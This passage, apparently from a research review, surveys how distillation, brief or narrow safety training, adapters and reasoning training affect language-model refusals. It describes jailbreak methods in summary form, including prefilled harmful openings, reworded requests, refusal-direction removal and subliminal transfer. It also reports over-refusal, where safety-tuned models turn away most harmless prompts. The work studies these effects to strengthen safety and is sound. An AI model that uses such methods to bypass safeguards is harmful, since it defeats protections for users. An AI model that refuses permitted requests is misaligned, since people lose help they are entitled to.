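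Single prompts provide better evidence. For one request for lessons in identity theft, the researchers drew ten answers from each of the Llama student's five traces. Three traces always led to refusal and two always led to full compliance. If the model had complied at random 40% of the time, the chance that all ten answers would agree within every trace would be less than one in a hundred billion.

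Next, the researchers took 32 such prompts for the Llama student and another 32 for gpt-oss-20b. They cut each trace off after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model finish it ten times from each point. In the Llama student, the outcome was usually settled early, often by the end of the first sentence. In gpt-oss-20b, it developed gradually over the trace.

To check the role of the first sentence, they started the Llama student's trace with a chosen opening and let it continue 15 times. Two openings for the identity theft request, both of which went on to mention stolen credit cards, had opposite results:

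| Opening of the trace | Llama student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The sentences mean nearly the same thing, but one treats the crime as a problem to solve and the other as somebody's request. The other published examples show the same contrast. Of 28 openings for six requests, nine describe someone as "asking", and all nine scored 0.07 or less in the Llama student. Of the other 19, 15 scored above 0.3. These examples are hand-picked, and a few go against the pattern, but the training data suggests a plausible but untested explanation. The mathematics trace that DeepSeek published as an example begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem". DeepSeek kept only reasoning samples that reached a correct answer, so a student that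 starts a trace this way has been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples in which an answer follows.

Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited the pattern from R1. That fits the results in the Qwen student, but the openings all came from the Llama student, and the researchers did not try them on R1 or on a model with a different teacher. A sentence that accepts the task might push almost any reasoning model towards completing it.

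The researchers also suggest that distillation may teach the form of deliberation without all of its function, which would explain why the Llama student decides so much sooner than gpt-oss-20b. That is possible, but the two models also differ in size, architecture and safety training. They were also tested on different prompts, because the researchers picked prompts on which each model was inconsistent. The published examples for the Llama student include identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic. Those for gpt-oss-20b are more borderline, such as a post arguing that surrogacy should be illegal, and a model may take longer to decide harder cases. A smaller worry is that the judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the four models under test.

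The last experiment removed the refusal direction, the pattern in a model's internal vectors that Marbut and colleagues also studied. This increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in models without a reasoning trace, and it typically lowered their scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models, distilled or not, seems to be harder to separate from their other abilities.

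The identity theft result matters most for evenness. The wording of the request never changed, yet whether the Llama student refused depended on how it happened to restate the request. A request's wording presumably influences the restatement, so small changes in wording could produce large changes in refusal. This does not involve a router, since both of these students are dense.

### Distilling on harmless tasks

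Measuring how distillation itself affects refusals requires a control, because almost any further training, even on harmless data, can erode refusals. The best control would be the same student model, trained in the same way on text from a source other than the teacher.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, came fairly close. They took three small models that already refused harmful requests and distilled larger models of the same families into them, using 11,435 harmless instructions and reference answers. The loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the teacher's probabilities. The control students trained on the reference answers alone.

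The researchers also varied the prompt template. A chat template surrounds each message with special markers that show whose turn it is, while the plain format has only ordinary text. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each student fulfilled when tested in the chat format.

| Student and test | Before training | Chat, no teacher | Chat, distilled | Plain, no teacher | Plain, distilled |
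|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 12.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 17.8 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 35.2 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |

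(The main results give 28.71 for Gemma on SORRY-Bench in the plain format without a teacher, which is also Llama's figure for the chat format. The appendix has 17.80, which looks more likely to be right.)

Training in the chat format made every student less safe on both tests, with or without distillation from a teacher. The distilled students did worse than the controls trained without a teacher in only three of the six rows. Gemma's jump on SORRY-Bench, the most alarming in the study, was slightly larger without a teacher. So in most of these results, the damage comes from fine-tuning on harmless conversations, and the teacher adds little to it.

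Llama on HarmBench is the exception. The distilled student was about 17 points worse than its control in both formats, but this result depends on the version of the probability-matching loss. With two other versions, the student fulfilled about 26.5% of the requests after training in the chat format, only 4 points more than its control. After training in the plain format, it fulfilled about 12.5%, almost the same as before training.

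Budathoki and colleagues also gave the teacher and the student different formats. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% when only the student used the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher did, and 51.4% when both did. They conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the damage, but the damage seems to require the chat template in both models. The results for mixed formats do not include task performance, so these students may have stayed safe because they learned less overall.

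#### The gap between formats

The researchers recommend distilling in the plain format and deploying the student in the chat format. This advice looks worse after a further test, in which they gave the students harmful requests in the plain format too. Students trained in the plain format had seemed to refuse almost as well as the original models in the chat format, but their refusals had eroded mainly in the format they trained in. When tested in the plain format, they fulfilled many more harmful requests than the original models did. On SORRY-Bench, the share fulfilled rose from 19.9% to 41.0% for Gemma and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen.

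This is the closest these experiments come to measuring evenness, because the requests are the same and only the input format changes. The next table gives the SORRY-Bench rate in the plain format minus the rate in the chat format, in percentage points.

| Student | Before training | Distilled, chat | Distilled, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.4 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9 | 20.2 | 21.8 |
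| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.6 | 13.1 | 22.7 |

Distillation widened the gap in all six cases on one test, but on HarmBench it widened the gap in three and narrowed it in three. The study has no comparable figures for the students trained without a teacher. The two groups looked so similar in the chat format that ordinary fine-tuning may well have widened the gap as much.

### Distilling refusals in ten languages

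If harmless data weaken refusals, the obvious remedy is to distil the refusals themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its answers to about 28,000 safety prompts in ten languages, fine-tuned three open models on those answers, and tested the models on 3,150 harmful prompts from another dataset. Six of the ten test languages were absent from the training data.

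o1-mini gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. The students should have moved towards that figure, but all three moved away from it. The table gives unsafe answers as percentages, before and after training. High-resource languages are those with plenty of training text, here Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, and the low-resource ones are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

| Student | All languages | High-resource | Low-resource | All languages, simple refusals only |
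|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 20.2 → 20.4 | 12.5 → 5.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 7.2 → 25.3 | 5.0 → 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 8.0 → 14.1 | 5.7 → 4.0 |

Llama's overall rise could easily be chance (p was about 0.73 over repeated runs), but the rises for Qwen and Gemma were clear. Qwen also became less even across languages. The gap between its rates in low-resource and high-resource languages grew from 5.3 points to 9.7, and the ratio between them rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2. Gemma's gap roughly doubled too, but its ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.5 because it got much worse in every language.

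Before training, Qwen seemed safe partly because it often failed to give a valid answer. In Swahili, 87% of its answers were invalid, meaning incoherent or irrelevant. Training made it somewhat more fluent, and unsafe answers rose by about as much as invalid ones fell. An evaluator who counted only unsafe answers would have wrongly concluded that distillation had broken Qwen's refusals, when Qwen had been giving invalid answers instead of refusing.

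Zhang and colleagues compared the students only with the same models before distillation, not with models trained on text from another source, so the main result can't separate the effect of distillation from that of fine-tuning in general. A follow-up experiment does narrow down the cause. Another model sorted o1-mini's answers and classed 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" cases, such as answers that carefully discussed controversial history or handled an unsafe role-play. When the researchers trained new students on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's safety declined less than half as much as in the main experiment.

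So fine-tuning doesn't have to erode refusals, and a student can learn a teacher's refusals when they appear plainly in the training data. The follow-up also weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' explanations, that narrow training made the students forget what they knew. Llama's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all of the answers and to 61.5% after training on the simple refusals. It forgot about the same amount of mathematics both times, but became less safe after the first training and much safer after the second.

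A student that has seen only flat refusals could start refusing harmless requests that sound risky, but the researchers did not measure over-refusal. o1-mini's boundary answers were also the ones that showed how to engage with a sensitive subject safely. A capable teacher may be able to do this, while a small student copies the engagement without the judgement behind it.

### Weakening the teacher by degrees

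Harmless text can also carry information about the teacher's refusals. In 2025, Cloud and others showed that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), König, Kazmi and colleagues measured how much of a teacher's failure to refuse passes to the student in this way.

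They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as teachers and suppressed the refusal direction in each at five strengths. Each weakened teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and a student from the same family trained on the answers. A control student trained on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts. The researchers tested everything on 100 harmful requests and worked out the share of the weakening that reached the student:

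*transfer ratio = (student's harmful rate − control student's rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate)*

The table leaves out the mildest setting, at which the teachers had barely changed and the ratio means little.

| Family and strength | Teacher | Student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, normal | 1% | 2% | – |
| Llama 2, second | 14% | 1% | −0.08 |
| Llama 2, third | 45% | 5% | 0.07 |
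| Llama 2, fourth | 94% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Llama 2, strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, normal | 4% | 6% | – |
| Qwen2.5, second | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5, third | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5, fourth | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5, strongest | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The Qwen student inherited part of its teacher's weakening at every setting shown, including 61% of it at the strongest setting. The Llama student hardly changed until its teacher had almost stopped refusing. Llama's last row is less reliable than the others because 19% of that teacher's outputs on the test were garbled.

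This is the best-controlled of the three experiments. The control students received the same number of training steps on the same prompts and finished within two percentage points of the normal teachers, so fine-tuning in general can't explain a rise to 60%. The experiment doesn't establish whether the refusal direction is responsible. Disturbing the teachers in a random direction of similar size might also produce slightly odd text that affects a student in the same way, and the researchers did not test this.

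The experiment probably doesn't explain the R1 students. König and colleagues point out that subliminal learning seems to need a teacher and a student with closely related base models, but R1's students come from other companies' model families. The experiment is more relevant to a developer who distills its own large model into a smaller one from the same family and assumes that harmless training text must be safe.

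### Whose text the student learns from

The controls in the June and September 2026 experiments gave very different results. Fine-tuning on harmless answers barely affected refusals when the answers came from the normal teacher, a close relative of the student. In the chat format, fine-tuning on a standard set of reference answers more than tripled Gemma's harmful rate on SORRY-Bench. The two studies used different models, tests and amounts of training, so this is only weak evidence that the source of the answers matters. But it makes sense that training on text close to what a model would have written anyway should change it little.

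*ThinkSafe* (2026) supports this with evidence about reasoning ability. It compares safety training on a model's own text with training on another model's. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B became 25.3% safer after training on safety data generated by Qwen3-8B, but every pairing across model families noticeably damaged the student's reasoning. So text from a different model can teach refusals while disrupting other things the student had learned.

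None of the three distillation experiments kept the content of the answers fixed and varied only who wrote them. Budathoki and colleagues removed the teacher's probabilities, and König and colleagues replaced a normal teacher with a weakened one. A student model could pass either test and still be harmed by unfamiliar text.

Mason-Williams and colleagues used stricter controls in work that did not study refusals. In one control, they replaced the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which contains no information. Students trained this way often had the best accuracy, which suggests that some of distillation's effect has little to do with the teacher. When students came to resemble a real teacher, their agreement with it grew more on questions the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. If refusals behave the same way, a student will copy its teacher's lapses more faithfully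 than its refusals. The June experiment measured only how lapses spread, so it doesn't show whether a teacher with unusually strong refusals would also pass those on through harmless text.

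## Refusals after short or narrow post-training

Distillation changes whose text a model learns from. A developer can also save money by doing less post-training, which could mean any of four things:

| What the developer cuts | What this mainly saves |
|---|---|
| Number of safety examples | Human work in writing, ranking and checking them |
| Share of the weights that training updates | Memory and some compute |
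| Reinforcement learning | Compute, plus the work of designing rewards |
| Rounds of testing and repair | Human work |

Reinforcement learning is expensive because the model has to write answers before anything can score them. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used eight nodes of H100 processors for training and 20 more to generate answers. Training on a few hundred safety examples costs almost nothing by comparison.

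Developers usually cut the share of updated weights with low-rank adapters, or LoRA. Training freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

*W′ = W + (α ÷ r) × B × A*

α scales the correction. *B* has only *r* columns and *A* has only *r* rows, so with *r* = 1, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the matrix's roughly 16.8 million.

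### Shallow safety training

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the 330 harmful requests then in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when its answers were made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned in pretraining that text opening with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions. A model could therefore do well on an ordinary safety test even if safety training had taught it little more than how to begin a refusal.

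To see whether real models take this shortcut, the researchers obtained a harmful answer to each request and gave the same text to the aligned model and its base model. At each position *k*, they compared the two models' predictions for the next token:

*D(k) = KL(aligned model's probabilities ‖ base model's probabilities), given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer*

In both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, *D(k)* was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the aligned model predicted the rest much as the base model did. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, describes the same pattern.

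Suppose that safety training cuts the chance of a compliant opening from 70% to 1% and changes nothing else. In a plain test, 1% of answers would be harmful. But any wording that makes a compliant opening likely again would fully restore the old behaviour. Refusals could fail to generalize this way in a dense model, with no router or teacher involved.

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the shortcut. First, people don't naturally write example answers that start giving harmful instructions and then refuse, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't cover that case. Second, reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalized.

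They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to stop partway through such answers and refuse. They also trained it on harmless instructions paired with answers it had given before this training, which preserved the rest of its behaviour. The table shows attack success rates.

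| Test | Original model | After deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begun, 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begun, 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated jailbreak, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Automated jailbreak, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The first two rows are close to what the model practised. The jailbreak rows are a better test of generalization because the request changes and the model writes the whole answer itself. In those rows, the attack success rate fell by half or more but stayed well above zero. Half of the added training used ordinary refusals, which may account for some of this drop. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient. The model's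 win rate on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, which is reassuring about its usefulness but doesn't measure over-refusal.

A second experiment in the same study links the first few tokens to the loss of refusals in later training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on dialogue summaries raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. With a penalty that kept mainly the first five tokens close to the original model's predictions, the rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarize almost as well. Gemma's rate hardly changed with or without the penalty.

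Qi and colleagues chose Llama 2 and Gemma because the models' safety training was more rigorous than that of most open models and closest to what leading companies do. A small budget therefore doesn't explain their shallow refusals, and training on ten times as many ordinary refusals would leave both proposed causes in place. Cheaper models' refusals might be even shallower, but the study didn't test any, so it provides no evidence about them. The repair took only 256 examples of an unusual kind.

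The training procedure also affects how far into an answer safety training reaches. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as the standard form, and the advantage held between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer. Models seem to have the relevant information at that point but fail to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that their internal signal of harmfulness gets clearer as a harmful answer goes on. Reasoning models may differ, since they can settle on a refusal partway through the reasoning trace, as Yamaguchi and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b.

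### How many safety examples a model needs

Early work suggested that a model can learn to respond safely to most sensitive prompts from very few examples. *LIMA* (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 curated examples, 13 of which concerned safety. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when that intent was only implied. Ten prompts are too few to reliably estimate how often it responds safely to malicious requests.

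In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA mishandled more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

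They also trained some models on questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests phrased as instructions to write a guide. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often. So in these models, all of which were dense, refusals carried over only partly between two plain English versions of a request.

More recent studies test models on prompts that differ more from the training data, and report over-refusal as well as safety. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests, using a pool of about 40,000 prompts, then tested it on other kinds of harm.

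| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful political requests refused | 9.5% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe answers, broader harms | 26.3% | 0.1% |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 2.0% | 74.0% |

The third row suggests that much of the apparently near-perfect generalization in the second row, from one category to the rest, was indiscriminate caution. Narrow safety training can leave refusals narrow, but it can also make a model refuse almost anything that sounds sensitive.

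The proportion of safety examples may matter more than their number. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes the safety training of a small Brazilian Portuguese model. The developers increased the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusal examples, but didn't add any general data. The general data's share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the proportion fixed most of this. The model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis, so the developers added more examples of giving that kind of help.

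This also illustrates the value of repeated testing and repair, since each round exposed a fault that the previous one had introduced or missed. A developer with money for only one round would have shipped the over-refusing version. The probes were small, though, with 34 prompts for over-refusal and 16 for safety. In a separate scan of different mixtures, safety on held-out prompts began to decline before over-refusal reached its lowest point, so no mixture was best on both.

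Adding more safety examples doesn't make up for a poor choice of answer. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety answers that state a refusal, answers that only explain what is wrong with the request, and answers that do both. Models trained only on explanations refused fewer harmless prompts, and this held as the safety set grew from 256 to 2,048 examples. *SafeCoT* (2025), which concerns models that also take images, likewise found that direct refusals led to over-refusal. It also tested cutting the unsafe training samples from 2,030 to as few as 100, and concluded that minimal supervision may be enough to improve safety.

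### What each stage adds or removes

OLMo 3 shows how refusals change at each stage of post-training, because Ai2 released the intermediate models. Like Ai2's earlier recipe, *Tulu 3* (2024), it uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then a form of preference training called direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning (RL), mostly on tasks that software can check. The Instruct models answer directly, and the Think models write a reasoning trace first. The table gives Ai2's own safety scores, where higher is safer.

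| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) independently tested the 7-billion-parameter versions and their base model in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. These figures are the percentage of final answers that a judge model marked as unsafe, so lower is safer.

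| Test | Base | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, RL | Think, SFT | Think, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 39.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 7.6 |
| AILuminate | 35.4 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 13.8 | 15.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for nearly all of the Instruct model's reduction in unsafe answers. It cut them by 36 points on SORRY-Bench, far more than any later stage did. On both of these tests, the safest Instruct model was the one trained with SFT alone. A developer who skipped the other two stages to save money would have ended up with a model much worse at mathematics and coding, but no less likely to refuse unsafe requests.

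This fits where Ai2 put its safety data. Safety prompts make up about 90,000 (4%) of the 2.27 million prompts for fine-tuning the 7B Think model and about 12,000 (6%) of the 200,000 prompts for its DPO stage. The reinforcement learning data has no safety category.

The effect of DPO is less clear. Latif and colleagues found that it raised the unsafe rate in both the Instruct and the Think model, while Ai2's safety scores for the same two models rose slightly, but the two evaluations used different tests and judges. DPO could plausibly do some harm because many of the pairs contrast an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B, which teaches the model to prefer capable answers rather than safe ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7B model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled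 during DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Pairs that contrast a strong model with a weak one raised the rate more than pairs judged by a GPT model. A more agreeable model might also refuse less, but the experiment didn't measure refusals.

Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model had very different effects depending on the training task. Ai2 also trained versions of OLMo 3 this way, starting from a base model that gives unsafe answers on 39.0% of SORRY-Bench. Latif and colleagues measured 10.3% unsafe answers after training on instruction following, 25.7% after code, 35.1% after mathematics and 55.7% after general tasks. The 10.3% may partly reflect useless answers rather than refusals.

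### Reasoning first or safety first

After fine-tuning alone, the Think models score 24 points lower than the Instruct models at 7B and 27 points lower at 32B. The gap may come from the training data rather than from reasoning, because Ai2 had DeepSeek R1 write the Think models' answers to the safety prompts, and R1 is itself rather weak at refusing.

Other evidence does point to reasoning training. When it comes after safety training, it tends to erode refusals, as Yan and colleagues found with mathematics problems. When safety training comes last, it restores them but costs some reasoning ability. *Safety Tax* (2025) gave this loss its name, and *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. In words:

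*safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it*

If safety training doesn't lower a model's reasoning score, there is no safety tax. *Safety Tax* also found that training on flat refusals made models safer than training on answers with safety reasoning, but lowered reasoning accuracy further. Later research, which *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews, got a better balance between safety and reasoning accuracy with shorter reasoning traces. A developer competing on reasoning benchmarks therefore has a reason, apart from price, to do less safety training.

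Adapters seem to avoid most of the loss in reasoning ability that refusal training can cause. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) trained three models distilled from R1 on harmful requests with flat refusals, updating either all the weights or only adapters. Both methods made the models about equally safe on two sets of harmful questions. Full fine-tuning lowered their scores in mathematics, science and coding, while adapters kept the scores close to the original. Adapters of rank *r* = 1 were sufficient for this.

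The researchers think adapters did better because refusing is a simple change, and full fine-tuning makes many unnecessary changes as well. In line with this, adapters lost their advantage when the researchers applied safety training to an ordinary instruction-following model, whose abilities they think occupy fewer dimensions and are easier to disturb. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also favours adapters, and compares them with full fine-tuning on both refusal examples and preference pairs.

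This cheap method doesn't reduce refusals of direct harmful requests. Whether it makes refusals less consistent across other kinds of prompts is unknown, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't test jailbreaks. Such a small correction might teach the model only how to begin a refusal, but full fine-tuning can do that too, as happened with Llama 2.

#### Why reasoning is not a form of low cost

Reasoning training makes a model more expensive to train, though it is easy to associate reasoning with low cost because R1 became famous for both. R1 received more post-training compute than V3 and refuses less under jailbreaks. The OLMo 3 Think models also needed long runs of reinforcement learning.

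Yan and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3's thinking mode can weaken refusals, even though the training is identical. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and on.

| Model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

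The rise in the largest model could be chance (p ≈ 0.054). All four rises were clear when the judge also counted harmful text in the trace. The developer's budget can't explain the rises, because both columns come from the same weights.

The same study reworded harmful requests in 20 styles. Under the most effective style, the Qwen3 models fulfilled 97.9% to 99.1% of requests with thinking on and 92.6% to 95.3% with it off. Thinking made refusals slightly less reliable on that style, but they almost always failed even without it.

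Reasoning models don't always have weak refusals, either. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 models and ranks gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b as the three safest. All three are mixture-of-experts reasoning models. The paper warns that post-training and distillation may systematically degrade safety, but its models differ in too many ways to show which part of post-training would be responsible.

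### More compute on the same examples

Most of these experiments change the safety data. Bianchi and colleagues increased the number of safety examples from 100 to 2,000, which lengthened a training run by less than 10%, so compute stayed nearly constant. Testing whether short training itself weakens refusals requires holding the safety data constant and varying compute.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did a limited version of this, testing their models after every pass through the same refusal examples, up to five passes with full fine-tuning and ten with adapters. This can show how much training plain refusals need, but not whether extra passes help refusals carry over to new wordings, because the tests included no new wordings.

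In a larger case, Ai2 first stopped the reinforcement learning of its OLMo 3 32B Think model at 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 steps on the same dataset and released the result as OLMo 3.1 Think. The safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Only one of the model's other published scores, on a test of instruction following, improved more, but Ai2's summary of the gains doesn't mention safety.

The cause is unclear. The data has no safety category, but about 7,000 of its 105,000 prompts come from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set, which included safety prompts. If some of those passed Ai2's filters, a judge model would have rewarded answers that resembled the reference refusals, and training for three times as many steps would have reinforced refusals further. The model may also have become better at following rules in general. This is one run of one model, but it suggests that stopping early can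 leave a reasoning model less safe than longer training on the same data would.

Latif and colleagues show that training on a few examples can still take a lot of compute. They tried to restore refusals in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with only 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. At each step, their method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored better. Training generated 90,000 answers, an average of 3,000 per prompt. The share of unsafe responses to 200 other harmful prompts fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and accuracy in mathematics barely changed.

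When the researchers removed a term that holds the weights near their starting values, the same 30 prompts and number of steps gave only 13.8%. So this term in the training method accounted for most of the gain. The researchers trained each version only once, used the same judge for training and testing, and didn't measure over-refusal.

These three cases vary the amount or method of training while holding the examples fixed, and two have results relevant to how often a model refuses. The claim about cheap post-training concerns the gap in refusals between familiar and unfamiliar forms of the same request, and none of the cases reports that gap at different amounts of compute.

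## Differences in safety data as a rival explanation

Developers of cheap models may have given them less, narrower or different safety data, and the architecture and training method may hardly matter. This would be a simpler explanation for poor refusals than routing, distillation or short post-training. If it is correct, a dense model trained on R1's safety data would refuse as badly as R1 does, and better data would fix R1's refusals without any change to its experts.

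Some of the earlier evidence fits this explanation. OLMo 2 and OLMoE have different architectures but similar safety training data, and they refused with similar consistency. Two of the three student models trained on o1-mini's answers became safer only when the training text excluded the borderline ones.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish little about their safety data. The table summarizes what *DeepSeek-R1* and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reveal.

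| Models | Documented safety training | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Safety reward model based on answers to 106,000 labelled prompts; 12,000 harmlessness questions for reinforcement learning | Mix of languages, harms and wordings |
| R1's six distilled models | No safety stage | Number of refusals among the general samples |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Filtering of pretraining text; training to reason over written safety policies; training on conflicting instructions | Amount of safety data |

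R1's safety training was probably smaller than the figure of 106,000 suggests. DeepSeek used those prompts to train the reward model, which then scored R1's answers to questions from the separate pool of 12,000. R1 answered 32 different questions per step in the first stage of reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek kept most of the same settings for the second. The safety reward applied only in the last 400 steps, so if the second stage also used 32 questions per step, R1 would have seen at most 400 × 32 = 12,800 questions of all kinds in those steps. DeepSeek also had 66,000 questions about helpfulness. If it drew on the two pools in proportion to their size, about 2,000 of the questions would have concerned safety, and fewer after accounting for those on mathematics and code.

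*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* goes further and describes R1 as not having had extensive safety training. That description may have been written without knowledge of the reward model, since the paper was published in April 2025, when DeepSeek was still collecting results for its safety report.

The gaps in the table limit what we can conclude about the rival explanation. OpenAI has not published the size of its safety data, so nobody outside the company can check whether R1 had less safety data than gpt-oss. The documents show only that the two had different kinds. Safety data is most clearly missing for R1's distilled models, for which Yamaguchi and colleagues also found no documented safety training.

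### Training a model on written rules

OpenAI trained gpt-oss with a method called deliberative alignment, which it first used on its o-series of reasoning models. That series includes o1-preview, the model with the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's test. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It takes a prompt, adds the relevant part of its safety policy as a system prompt, and has a model write a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer.
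3. A reward model with access to the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It also removes the policy from the prompt, which leaves only the request, the trace and the answer.
4. OpenAI fine-tunes the reasoning model on these examples. The policy is no longer in front of the model, so the model has to learn to recall it.
5. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the model's new answers against the policy.

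Ordinary safety data show the model which requests to refuse but not the rule behind the refusals. Refusals of requests about burglary and car theft fit the rule "don't help with theft", but they also fit "refuse anything that mentions a lock". A model that learned the second rule would refuse to help a locked-out tenant and might help a pickpocket. A written policy specifies which rule applies.

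In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to take payments that the police cannot trace. o1 decodes the message, recalls that the policy forbids helping with wrongdoing, and refuses. OpenAI reports that the method generalizes strongly to situations unlike those in training. But it mainly compares o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which differ from o1 in far more than their safety training.

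#### gpt-oss as a counterexample

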